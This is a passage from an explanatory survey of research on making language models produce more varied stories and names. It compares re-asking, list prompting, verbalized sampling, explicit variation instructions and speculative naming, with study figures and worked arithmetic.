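| GPT-4.1 | 9.39 | 13.84 | 16.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.16 | 10.69 | 12.76 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 4.13 | 5.98 | 7.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.54 | 14.20 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.30 | 9.84 | – |

Asking again and sampling fresh answers might be nearly tied if both used the same number of answers. Fresh answers seem to gain more in total, but for the three models with a figure in the last column, they used about three times as many tokens as a single answer, which suggests that each total covers three samples. GPT-4.1 gained 4.45 points from asking again once and 6.65 points from two additional fresh answers, or about 3.3 points each. The other two models also gained more per answer from asking again, but the difference was smaller. These differences overstate the advantage of asking again, since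 a second answer usually adds more than a third, and the fresh average includes both.

Some of the gain from asking again also comes from the model simply listing more connections. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 2.84 factual connections in its first answer, and 9.37 after the second. It was cautious on this task, and a request for more seems to have led it to write a longer list. Someone who asks for a second story gets one story either way, so this part of the benefit doesn't carry over to fiction.

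Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, made a fairer comparison by giving each procedure the same budget. One procedure sampled answers independently, and another produced them in sequence, with all the earlier ones in view. The sequential answers were more diverse and of similar quality. However, the researchers measured diversity in wording and in the flow of the computation, and neither measure shows whether a story has a new plot.

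CREATE also includes a test like Thennal D K and Hatzel's. For 300 questions, Wadhwa and colleagues took each model's best connections and measured how far each was from the nearest one in a pool of answers from all the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.02 with the ordinary prompt and 0.06 when they asked again. None of the other prompts they tried with GPT-5 mini scored above 0.03, so explicitly asking it to diverge from its earlier answers did lead to less common ideas. The average quality of those connections fell only slightly, from 3.76 to 3.60 out of 5.

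But 0.06 is still a very short distance. It corresponds to a cosine distance of about 0.28 between embeddings, and Wadhwa and colleagues found that pairs below 0.4 were almost always variations on very similar connections. GPT-5 mini had moved away from its first answer, but mostly toward connections that other models had also made. The story experiment had a similar result, though this task has little in common with fiction. In both cases, a model that was asked again produced something different from its earlier output but still close to what language models produce in general.

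### Long runs

Few experiments have tested long conversations in which a user keeps asking for more stories, partly because they are expensive. Each request resends all the earlier stories, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of stories. At 850 tokens per story, about the average length in Hamilton and Mimno's collection, ten stories require the model to process 38,250 tokens of earlier text. Fifty stories, which total only 42,500 tokens themselves, require it to process more than a million.

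Luo and colleagues ran some of the longest tests. They studied what they call search quests, in which someone looks through many ideas for a research topic, a wedding dress or a story before choosing one. But their best-known figures come from fresh samples rather than long conversations. They asked GPT-5.1 a thousand separate times to list five interesting battlefields, and it named only 19 different ones, all in Europe and America. With another prompt, 250 ideas from 50 separate requests fell into 35 groups. These figures show how quickly fresh samples start to repeat, but they don't measure what happens when a model can see what it has already suggested.

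In one procedure, Luo and colleagues kept the full conversation history. They asked GPT-3.5 for five ideas on a topic, such as museum exhibitions or video games, and then asked it 49 times to "Generate 5 more ideas". They repeated this for 50 topics and had GPT-4o rate how much the two responses in each pair differed. The average rating was 0.91, compared with 0.64 for fresh samples, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the ideas were still relevant to the topic (98.1%, compared with 99.7% for fresh samples).

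This is a large improvement, but an average over pairs can't show when a model runs out of new ideas. A model could give ten completely different responses in a conversation and then repeat all ten four more times. If you picked two of the 50 responses at random, the chance that they were the same would be 4 in 49, so the average rating would be about 0.92. That is slightly higher than GPT-3.5's actual score, even though the model in this example produced nothing new after the tenth response.

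A running count of different ideas is more informative. Luo and colleagues show one for a single topic, books on eighteenth-century world history. Over 50 turns, the conversation with full history produced fewer different ideas than any version of their method, which inserts random words to divert the model. The total must therefore have been below the maximum of 250, so GPT-3.5 had started to repeat itself before the end, even though the conversation contained every earlier idea. The comparison doesn't show at which turn new ideas stopped. In a later summary, Luo and colleagues say more generally that models "repeat ideas when asked for more".

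The limit surely depends on the subject. In the long runs with their own method, new ideas became scarce much sooner for fashion accessories than for advertising campaigns, because there are fewer kinds of accessory to suggest. The range of possible plots for stories is enormous, so the subject shouldn't impose a limit within 50 turns, though a model's habits might. GPT-3.5 is also several years old, and its ideas were no longer than a line each. A current model could keep going longer, or it could settle into a pattern sooner because each full story gives it much more text to imitate. Thennal D K and Hatzel's conversations, with at most eight stories each, are too short to show which happens.

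### Does the wording matter?

People ask for a second story in many ways, which don't all mean quite the same thing. Repeating the original prompt gives the model no reason to change anything, though the model could take it as a sign that the first story was unsatisfactory. "Another story" asks for one more of the same kind, so a second fairy tale is a good response. "A different story" asks for a contrast but leaves the model to decide what should differ, and a new heroine in a new village might seem enough. "As different as possible" rules out such a small change, at least in principle.

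The experiments used all of these, sometimes in combination.

| Follow-up request | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt again | Benzon | Fewer heroines named Elara, almost the same plots |
| Five "more" ideas | Luo and colleagues | Higher ratings for diversity than fresh samples |
| "More/different" connections | Wadhwa and colleagues | More connections, most of them close to other models' |
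| A different answer | Zhang and colleagues | About as varied as eight people |
| "Another" story, "as different" as possible | Thennal D K and Hatzel | Stories still much closer to one another than to human stories |

None of these studies changes only the wording of the request, so the table doesn't show how the phrases rank. Each row has its own models, task and measure, and a ranking based on the last two rows would put the stronger request below the weaker one. Thennal D K and Hatzel's request contains both "another" and "as different as possible", so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two phrases.

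Two further studies come closer to testing the effect of phrasing. Jain and colleagues compared a general request for a different response with requests tailored to each type of task. For a problem with one correct answer, for instance, the tailored request explains that only the method of solving it can vary. But the tailored requests differ from the general one in more than phrasing, because they also tell the model what to change.

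*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) invented a word for diversity and taught it to Gemma, an open model from Google. The training examples came from a stronger model, which was given up to four earlier responses and asked for a new one. Adding the invented word to a prompt then made Gemma's guesses in a number-guessing game much more varied. So a single word can change how varied a model's answers are, if training has given the word that meaning. This doesn't show whether asking for a "different" story already produces more variety than asking for "another", and users can't type the invented word into an ordinary chatbot.

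A researcher could run a simple, direct test by writing the same first story into the history of many separate conversations, adding one of the four requests to each, and having readers judge whether the second story has the same plot. Only the second story from each conversation should count, because later ones depend on it. If the plot recurred half the time after "another story" and 30% of the time after "a different story", about 93 conversations per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all four wordings would therefore take fewer than 400 short stories. The researcher would need to repeat the test with several first stories, since a model may change the plot more often after a story about a lighthouse keeper than after one with a premise it seldom writes about.

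## Asking for several stories at once

A user who wants five stories can also ask for all of them in one message, which researchers call list prompting. If x₅ is a prompt that asks for five stories, the model's reply is a single draw of the whole set:

p(s₁, …, s₅ | x₅) = p(s₁ | x₅) × p(s₂ | x₅, s₁) × … × p(s₅ | x₅, s₁, …, s₄)

With five separate requests, every factor would be p(s | x), and no story could affect another. In a list, the model conditions each story on the earlier ones, much as it does when a user keeps asking for another. But the input is a request for five stories, so even the first one comes from a different distribution than p(s | x). A model that reasons before it answers can also plan the whole set in advance.

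Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for a list of stories can add variety even if the model's output hardly varies. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Five separate requests for a story produce five copies of one story, while a single request for five stories produces one reply containing five stories that can differ from each other. Repeating that request would produce the same five stories.

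### Verbalized sampling step by step

Zhang, Yu and colleagues add a number to each item in the list. They call their method verbalized sampling, because the model writes out a probability distribution in words. It has three steps:

1. The user asks for several responses, each with its probability.
2. The user, or a program, separates the texts from the numbers.
3. The user draws one text at random, either weighted by the numbers or with equal chances, or simply reads them all and chooses.

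The researchers' ready-made prompt goes in the system message, where developers put standing instructions. It tells the model to answer every query with five alternatives and to mark each one off with tags, so that a program can find the text and its numeric probability. The last sentence asks for random samples and has two possible endings. One names the "full distribution", while the other, meant to bring out less typical responses, names the "tails" and allows only responses with a probability below 0.10. The user then sends an ordinary request, such as "Write a short story about a bear."

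With the second ending, the five probabilities add up to less than 0.5, so a program has to rescale them before making a weighted draw. Weighting also reduces variety. If the model gives five stories probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, two weighted draws produce the same story 27% of the time, compared with 20% when every story is equally likely.

When the model wrote stories beginning "Without a goodbye" separately, they were all about Elara's disappearance. With verbalized sampling, one story has a childhood friend send an email announcing a move to Patagonia. In another, the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third, a DJ collapses behind the turntables. For the opening "He was still in the building", three separate requests had each produced a detective hunting a suspect. Verbalized sampling produced a writer alone in a library during a storm, a scientist guarding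 a dangerous anomaly, and an old man wandering through his own memories.

The plots differ, though the researchers chose the examples to illustrate their method. The names varied less than the plots. A story from a third opening has characters called Kaelen and Lyra, and another has a Commander Thorne, all names that sound typical of AI fiction.

### Stories, poems and jokes

In their main experiment, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a story from its opening words, continuing a poem, and writing a joke on a topic. They collected 30 outputs per prompt with each procedure. For the list methods, they made six separate requests for five outputs each. For asking again, they used one long conversation and requested "another response" in each follow-up.

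The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. The table shows averages over nine models for stories and poems, and ten for jokes. Diversity is the average embedding distance between outputs, as a percentage. Quality scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and appear to be out of 100.

| Procedure | Story diversity | Poem diversity | Joke diversity | Story quality |
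|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 22.3 | 11.4 | 30.0 | 59.7 |
| Asking for another | 26.0 | 14.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Plain list | 29.6 | 18.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 34.7 | 21.9 | 62.5 | 56.5 |
| The same, reasoning first | 38.2 | 25.8 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| The same, over several turns | 36.0 | 23.2 | 62.8 | 59.0 |

Verbalized sampling produced stories 1.6 times as diverse as separate requests did, poems 1.9 times as diverse and jokes 2.1 times as diverse. Asking for a plain list achieved 59% of the improvement on stories, 66% on poems and 85% on jokes. Jokes had the most room for improvement, because a model asked for a joke about cars in five separate requests told the same one every time.

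Plain lists also produced more varied stories and poems than asking for another, even though the model had every earlier output in context when asked for another and generated each of the six lists without access to the others. But asking for another did not reduce quality, while plain lists lowered story quality by 2.7 points. Verbalized sampling lowered it by 3.1 points, so most of that loss came from the list format. The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini lost 6.7 points and Llama 6.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 lost nothing.

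Asking for the stories in batches, five more in each new turn, recovered most of the lost quality and kept the diversity. Having the model reason before writing the list raised diversity further. Reasoning barely helped with separate requests (23.2 for stories), but the researchers didn't test it with a plain list, so it's unclear whether it needs the probabilities to work.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that larger models benefit more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times those of smaller ones. For basic verbalized sampling, this is true of the poems but not of the stories, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained an average of 10.7 points and their smaller versions gained 11.4.

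The researchers also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from the same procedure on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The raters compared plots for stories, style for poems, and the setup and punchline for jokes.

| Procedure | Stories | Poems | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 2.74 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Plain list | 2.76 | 2.07 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.06 | 2.39 | 3.01 |

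The story ratings are the most relevant evidence here because they are about plot. Readers saw almost no benefit from a plain list and a moderate one from verbalized sampling. All the rated stories came from DeepSeek-R1, whose embedding distance rose from 24.8 with separate requests to 41.8 with plain lists. Plain lists therefore greatly increased embedding distance but barely changed how different the plots seemed.

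But the sample was small. Each average covers 30 pairs of stories on ten topics, and for eight of the topics only one person rated each pair. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.2, so the advantage of 0.30 over a plain list could easily be due to chance.

### Do the stated probabilities matter?

The embedding results favour including the probabilities. Verbalized sampling beat the plain list on stories with all nine models, on jokes with all ten, and on poems with seven of nine. Apart from the probabilities, the two prompts differed mainly in the answer format they required.

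The numbers a model writes next to its stories can't be the probabilities of those exact texts. If each token of a 200-token story had a probability of 0.5, the whole story would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and no model would write that. At best, a figure like 0.08 describes how common a kind of story is.

For short answers, the probabilities a model states can be informative. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for US states, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.13 and 0.12, compared with 0.44 for a list that treats all states equally. The stated probabilities are therefore useful for imitating the frequencies in that collection, though giving every state an equal chance produces more variety.

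In the story experiment, the numbers weren't used to choose the outputs, since all 30 stories came from six complete lists of five. Any benefit from the numbers must have come from asking the model to write them. Their exact definition seems not to matter much. The researchers tried seven, including a percentage and a "confidence" score, and none was consistently best. Perhaps asking for any such number prompts the model to include less typical responses as well as typical ones. This would fit the finding that when the prompt required every response to have a probability below a given limit, lower limits generally led to more diverse stories, poems and jokes. A model can respond to that instruction by writing something unusual, even if its probability estimates are meaningless.

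The researchers did use the probabilities to choose replies when they simulated people deciding how much of a $2 payment to give to charity. Weighted draws from five candidates produced donations closer to real people's than plain lists did. Draws with equal chances came closer still, but in that version the model also decided how many candidates to write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

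Other experiments cast doubt on whether the probabilities add much to a well-written request for a list. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods as baselines for their own technique. On chat questions and image descriptions, plain lists produced more diverse responses than verbalized sampling did with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two open models. Geng and colleagues suggest that plain lists did better than in the earlier study because the researchers had tuned the list length and collected far more outputs. The wording could also have contributed, since their list prompt asked for "diverse responses" that were each "meaningfully distinct", while Zhang, Yu and colleagues' prompt asked only for a number of responses.

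With stories, the method that gave more variety changed when low-quality stories were excluded. Geng and colleagues calculated an effective number of different stories, averaged over eight features such as premise, setting and narrator. For Opus 4.8, it was 9.7 with plain lists and 8.3 with verbalized sampling. After the researchers removed stories that scored below 95% of the average quality of separate requests, it was 5.7 with plain lists and 6.9 with verbalized sampling. But only the verbalized sampling prompt set a target of 400 words per story. The judge had instructions to give very low scores to one- or two-sentence summaries, so the difference in quality may come mostly from the word target rather than the probabilities.

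*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no general advantage in stating probabilities. It measured coverage, the share of the valid answers to simple questions that a model gave, with up to 100 answers. Stating probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% with one version of the prompt and from 83.0% to 89.3% with another. For GPT-4o, it lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% with the first version and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% with the second. The choice of version affected coverage more than the probabilities did. The two versions seem to differ in whether the instruction is in the user's message or the system message.

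Asking for probabilities is reasonable for fiction, since it adds only a few tokens and helped in the one study that compared otherwise similar prompts. But nobody has yet shown that it still helps when the request for a list also asks for different plots and sets a length for each story.

### A comparison on arithmetic problems

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues compared lists with independent answers and with a sequence in which the model could see its earlier answers. They tested five small versions of Qwen3 only on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each problem has one correct answer, so the diversity came from different ways of reaching it. The table shows averages over the five models. A step, such as 9 × 2 = 18, counts as different if it doesn't repeat an earlier calculation in the same set of solutions.

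| Procedure | Usable solutions | Share of different steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7 | 36% | 91% |
| List | 3.1 | 61% | 87% |
| Sequential | 4.8 | 63% | 85% |

The figures for independent and sequential solutions are comparable because both procedures produced nearly five solutions per problem. The list's figure is harder to judge because its prompt asked for "multiple different solutions" without giving a number, and smaller sets score higher on this measure. For example, five identical solutions that each repeat no steps would have 20% different steps, while three would have 33%.

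The loss of accuracy also varied between models. With the sequential procedure, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% to 73%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's stayed at 91%. Some of the loss may come from answers the researchers' software failed to read.

A maths problem has a fixed answer and only a few sensible ways to reach it, so these results may not carry over to stories. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues leave creative writing to future work.

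### Short stories, short lists and repeated sets

Long lists tend to contain very short stories. When Geng and colleagues used verbalized sampling without a target length, the models returned single sentences, so the researchers added the 400-word target. Even with that target, only 47% of Opus 4.8's stories passed the quality threshold, compared with 80% of those from separate requests. With plain lists and no target, 19% passed.

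Asking for fewer stories at once should help. Geng and colleagues tried lists of 8 to 256 items and settled on 8 for stories and 32 for chat and images. Since 8 was the smallest number they tried, a shorter list might have worked better for stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested lists of 1 to 20 poems and found that longer lists increased diversity but lowered quality.

Models may also return fewer items than the user requested. Geng and colleagues had this problem with verbalized sampling on Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, and limited its lists to eight items for every task. A program that collects stories this way should count them and request any that are missing, preferably in the same conversation, where the earlier stories are still in the model's context.

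Someone who needs more stories than fit in one good list has to send several requests. If the requests are in separate conversations, each list is a fresh sample, so the second can repeat stories from the first. Geng and colleagues point out that separate lists differ only through the random choice of tokens. When they removed that randomness from three open models, the diversity of pooled chat answers fell by 38% to 52%.

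The average distance between pairs of stories hides such repetition, as it does in a long conversation. If six requests each returned the same five stories, the average distance in the pool of 30 would still be 83% of the average for 30 stories that were all equally different from one another. The diversity scores in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' story experiment therefore can't show how much the six lists overlapped.

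Their test on factual questions gives a better idea, because the valid answers can be counted. For questions such as naming a US state, they collected 100 answers in five lists of 20. Separate requests covered an average of 10% of the valid answers, compared with 64% for plain lists and 67% for verbalized sampling. Even so, three lists without overlap would have been enough to name all fifty states.

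## Telling the model what to change or avoid

A user who asks for several stories can also say how they should differ. The instruction can be vague, such as a request for originality, or specific, such as a list of forbidden names. In the experiments, specific instructions had larger effects than vague ones, but mostly on the features they mentioned.

### Asking for originality

The vaguest instruction, a standing one used in the side experiment in NoveltyBench, helped only slightly. Zhang and colleagues called the model a producer of unique answers and told it to "strive to tell each user a novel answer".

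The models couldn't follow this instruction literally, because a model in a fresh conversation has no record of what it wrote for other users. The instruction is also the same every time, so it may replace one common answer with another. Suppose it lowers the probability of a lighthouse story from 50% to 1% and raises the probability of an undersea library story from 1% to 50%. Someone who reads one story is then more likely to get an unusual one, but a thousand stories are as repetitive as before.

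Rewording the prompt changes the input each time, but Zhang and colleagues found that this also helped only slightly. If a model's most likely answer is the same for every paraphrase, eight paraphrases will mostly produce that answer. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouses came from five versions of the same request, so the wording can matter very little.

### Naming the elements to vary

Jain and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for another piece of creative writing after an earlier response in the same conversation. The general request was "Can you generate a different response?" The specific one asked for new creative elements "such as tone, genre, point of view, theme, structure, etc."

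The researchers collected five responses to each of 45 creative prompts, and three language models judged how many of the five were different. The table shows the average counts and the quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model's fresh samples and follow-up responses used the same temperature.

| Model | Fresh samples | General request | Elements named | Quality, fresh samples | Quality, elements named |
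|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.40 | 2.44 | 3.31 | 4.78 | 4.63 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.24 | 2.98 | 4.62 | 4.69 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.87 | 2.31 | 3.64 | 4.73 | 4.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 3.82 | 3.45 |

For the three commercial models, naming the elements raised the number of different responses by 0.9 to 1.6 over the general request. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B also did well with the specific request, at 4.16 compared with 1.89 for fresh samples. Temperature had a much weaker effect. Raising it from 1 to 2 increased the figure for GPT-4o's fresh samples from 1.40 to 1.89.

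Naming the elements also helped when the models wrote all five responses in one reply. With a general request for five different responses, Claude's count was 3.05 and Gemini's was 2.67. Naming the elements raised these to 4.20 and 4.22. The five responses shared a limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 200 each, so they must have been short.

Mistral 7B is the exception. When it could see its earlier responses and received the general request, its answers were less varied than its fresh samples. They also shared more words, with vocabulary diversity falling from 0.72 to 0.51, so the model was probably copying its earlier text. The specific request only made its answers about as varied as fresh samples. Mistral may not always have received the right version of that request, because each model first had to classify the prompt and then received the instruction for that type of task. Mistral classified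 only 46% of all the study's prompts correctly, compared with 82% to 86% for the commercial models.

The judges looked for the same elements that the specific request lists. This gave the specific request an advantage over the general one, which didn't list them. Plot isn't one of these elements, so the high counts don't show that the models wrote four or five different plots.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the judges' definition. The average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.10 with the general request to 0.13 with the specific one for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 0.11 to 0.16 for Claude. However, embeddings reflect style as well as content, and the models had been asked to change their style. Jain and colleagues also tried the specific approach on the prompt for a metaphor about time, which models often answer with a river. In the excerpts they print, the models moved on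 to other ideas, changing the content and not just the tone.

### Does variety cost quality?

Quality fell for all five models when the request named the elements. The loss was small for the three commercial models, at 0.15 to 0.21 points, and larger for Mistral (0.37) and Llama (0.45). Jain and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from measuring both in ways that ignore the task.

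For their quality scores, a language model writes a checklist of three to five yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and a judge scores the response by how many it satisfies. The alternative is a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores every kind of answer in the same way. One such model gave 0.92 to a riddle about a map and only 0.07 to a riddle about footsteps, although both were "very good" by the checklist. Luo and colleagues' example of the low score for Tibetan sky burials also suggests that reward models mark down answers for being less typical. If they do, any method that produces unusual answers will appear to reduce quality.

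But a checklist can miss a loss of quality. One checklist for a four-line love poem covers only whether the response is a poem, is about love and has exactly four lines, so a dull poem can score 5 out of 5. Other checklists include more demanding criteria, such as a satisfying ending or freedom from clichés, but average scores are already near 4.7, which leaves little room to distinguish a competent story from a very good one.

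The reward model's average score for Claude's creative writing did fall, from 0.97 for fresh samples to 0.48 with the specific request, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The two measures use scales that can't be compared directly, so it is unclear which shows the greater loss. The results suggest that the larger models can vary the listed elements and still do what the prompt asks, while small models more often fail to. Neither measure shows whether readers enjoy the fifth story as much as the first.

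### Eight ways to get different names

The most detailed comparison of instructions is about characters' names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and extracted 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. Each model wrote about 200 stories with each of eight methods, 40% of them in English and 20% each in Spanish, French and German.

One method gave the model no guidance about names, another made a general request to avoid clichéd ones, and a third banned the 20 names the model had used most often without guidance. In a fourth, the model wrote the story with placeholders and chose the names in a second step. In a fifth, a reviewing program looked up each name in a database and asked for a rewrite if the model had used the name more than three times or it appeared in over 1% of all stories. The last three methods are versions of the researchers' own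 remedy, in which the model proposes five sets of names.

The table shows how each method changed the average collision probability, which was about 7% without guidance. The last two columns give the share of characters whose first name appears in an official register of real names, such as the US Social Security list for English.

| Method | Change in collision probability (percentage points) | Real names, English | Real names, German |
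|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 52% | 43% |
| Avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 46% | 42% |
| Ban on 20 names | −5.1 | 20% | 9% |
| Names chosen in a second step | −4.3 | 39% | 37% |
| Reviewing program | −6.0 | 38% | 21% |
| Five sets, no penalty for repetition | −6.2 | 43% | 39% |
| Five sets, moderate penalty | −6.5 | 44% | 37% |
| Five sets, strict threshold | −6.7 | 44% | 42% |

### "Avoid clichéd names"

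The general request was the only method that didn't help. The average collision probability rose slightly, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.6, so the request may have had no effect. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time. On average, a model gave its most common name to 22.8% of its characters, compared with 20.9% without guidance.

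Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that mentioning something to avoid may make it more likely to appear. Alternatively, a model may not treat Elara as a cliché. Hamilton and Mimno found in their count of published novels that human authors have hardly ever used the name, so a model that learned about clichés from human writing may avoid Jack and Mary instead. This explanation fits the fall in the share of real English names, from 52% to 46%, but not the rise in the share of real names in the French stories, from 76% to 81%. Asking the models which names are clichéd would be a simple test.

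Asking the model to avoid clichés didn't help with other habits either. The researchers counted the first four words of sentences, such as "in the heart of". In one set of stories, the most common opening's share was 32.5% without the request and 53.8% with it.

### Bans and displacement

A list of forbidden names worked much better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used their split of the collision probability between familiar and new names to see what replaced the forbidden ones. On average, the ban cut the part for familiar names from 0.0703 to 0.0021, but the part for new names rose from about 0.002 to 0.0142, the highest for any method. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters.

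These models showed displacement, replacing one common name with others. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories, but now named 44 Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Qwen 3.6 35B went from 74 characters named Elara to 30 named Zog. Ministral 3 14B gave its new most common name, Veyra, to 42 characters, more than the 30 it had previously named Elias.

The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The comparison overstates the effect, since less than a fifth of the repetition came back. The ban removed 6.8 percentage points of collisions between familiar names and added about 1.2 points between new ones, reducing the total from 7.3% to 1.6%.

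The improvement might seem smaller to a reader, because collision probability falls faster than the names' shares. With guidance, the most common name still went to 7.9% of the characters on average, more than a third of its share without guidance.

The ban also led the models to use more invented names. The share of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Invented names may suit a fantasy, but they are a problem in a realistic story. The figures don't show how well the names fit their stories, because a register can only show whether a name is real.

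The ban backfired with Llama 3.3 70B, raising the collision probability from 2.8% to 8.1%. Without guidance, the model gave its characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. After receiving the list of forbidden names, it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. Mozo Quesada and colleagues think that such a list signals to the model that naming matters.

A model trained to avoid certain phrases can also start overusing others. One version of Gemma, fine-tuned against common AI expressions, had a collision probability of 4.4%, about half that of the ordinary version, but Tiber was still its most common name. When the researchers also banned its 20 most common names, Fitzwilliam became the most common, with 51 characters.

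Bans on ordinary words may follow a similar pattern. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined a companion chatbot whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words. Relative to length, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer in its messages than in texts it wrote without this instruction, but a poetic style partly remained. For example, words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages the chatbot sent unprompted, compared with 3.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot used a single open model. Its messages also had a different purpose from the texts written without the instruction, so the ban may not explain the whole difference in how often the listed words appeared.

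Neither study tested a ban on a plot or setting. Mozo Quesada and colleagues expect displacement to affect phrases too, so that banning "shimmer" would bring more "glimmer", but they leave that test to future work. If settings behave the same way, a model told not to mention lighthouses could have Elias tend a clock tower instead and keep the rest of the story.

### Choosing names from five sets

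A fixed list can't contain names that become common only after the ban. The remedy that Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose, speculative naming, keeps count as the stories accumulate. The strict version works as follows:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders, such as [CHAR_1], where the names should go.
2. In a second request, the model proposes five sets of names for that story and gives each set a probability, as in verbalized sampling.
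3. A program scores every name by the larger of two figures: its share of the characters in the model's stories without guidance, and its share of the characters so far in the current run.
4. The program rejects every set that contains a name with a score of 2% or more. From the sets that remain, it takes the one with the highest stated probability. If none remains, it takes the set with the lowest total score.
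5. The program puts the names into the story and adds them to the running count.

The running count is meant to limit displacement. Suppose a model never used the name Kaelen without guidance, but 9 of the first 300 characters in the new run are called Kaelen. The name's score is now 3%, so the program rejects any set that includes it until its share falls below 2%. The count takes effect only once the run has more than 50 named characters, and names repeated more often before then.

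The version with a moderate penalty has no cut-off. It draws a set at random, with weights

weight of set i = p_i × e^(−10 s_i)

where p_i is the set's stated probability and s_i is the sum of its names' scores. Suppose the model offers only two sets, one containing Elara with a probability of 0.6 and a total score of 0.2, and one with unused names and a probability of 0.4. The weights are 0.6 × e⁻², or about 0.08, and 0.4. The chance of getting Elara falls from 60% to 17%.

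The strict version lowered the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%. None of the remaining collisions involved the familiar names, but the researchers point out that this is weak evidence because the program rejects those names by design. The figure for new names is more informative, at 0.0036, about a quarter of the figure under the ban. Real names also remained fairly common, at 44% in English and 42% in German.

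Most of the improvement came from the five sets rather than the running count. When the program drew a set using the stated probabilities, with no penalty for repetition, the collision probability fell by 89%, to 0.8%. Placeholders alone helped much less. When the model chose the names in a second step without offering alternatives, the fall was 4.3 points instead of 6.2, and Elara was still the most common name in many models.

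The running count matters most for models with a very strong favourite. With no penalty, each request for five sets was a fresh sample, and Qwen 3.5 9B gave the name Elara to 9–12% of its characters throughout a run of 209 stories. With either penalty, Elara soon stopped being the most common name.

### What the name experiment leaves open

The 0.4% depends on counting Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Two-part names like these made up 39–43% of all names with speculative naming, compared with 3–5% without guidance. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted first names only, the strict version's collision probability was 1.0%, hardly better than the reviewing program's 1.1%. Both are far below the original 7%.

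The paper is inconsistent about whether the program scores first names or full names. Full names seem more likely, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still produced eight characters named Kaelen Voss, eight named Kaelen Thorne and five named Kaelen Vane. Scoring first names should have prevented most of these.

It is also unclear whether readers notice the improvement. Three people, one of them the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In 12 of the pairs, one story came from the strict version and the other was written without guidance about names. The readers found the strict version's names more natural in six of these pairs and less natural in two, with four ties. They found the story written without guidance more creative in seven of the ten pairs where they had a preference. Both results could easily be due to chance.

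Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as a plain request, while the ban uses 1.34 times as many. Speculative naming also needs a program and a sample of the model's ordinary stories. Someone who wants only ten stories would probably not reach the 50 named characters at which the running count starts to matter, so most of the benefit would come from asking for five sets of names and choosing one.

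None of this is likely to change the plot much, because the model finishes the story before it proposes any names. The placeholders could still have some effect, since they keep a name like Elara from influencing the sentences that follow it. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues found little sign of a broader change. Lexical diversity barely changed, and with the moderate penalty, the average embedding similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. That drop was mostly in the models that had repeated names the most, and the new names alone might account for it.

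## Getting variety across separate conversations

A model can give each user varied stories within a conversation and still repeat the same few plots across many conversations. Suppose a model always answers a prompt with a lighthouse story. When a user asks for a different one, it writes about a bakery half the time and about a clockmaker the other half. If a thousand users each ask for a second story, every user gets two different plots, but the 2,000 stories have only three plots among them: 1,000 are about a lighthouse, about 500 are about a bakery and about 500 are about a clockmaker.

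No single conversation repeats a plot. Yet two users' second stories have the same plot half the time, and two stories drawn from the whole collection match about 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). Only 1,000 of the 1,999,000 possible pairs come from the same conversation, so variety within conversations has almost no effect on the overall match rate.

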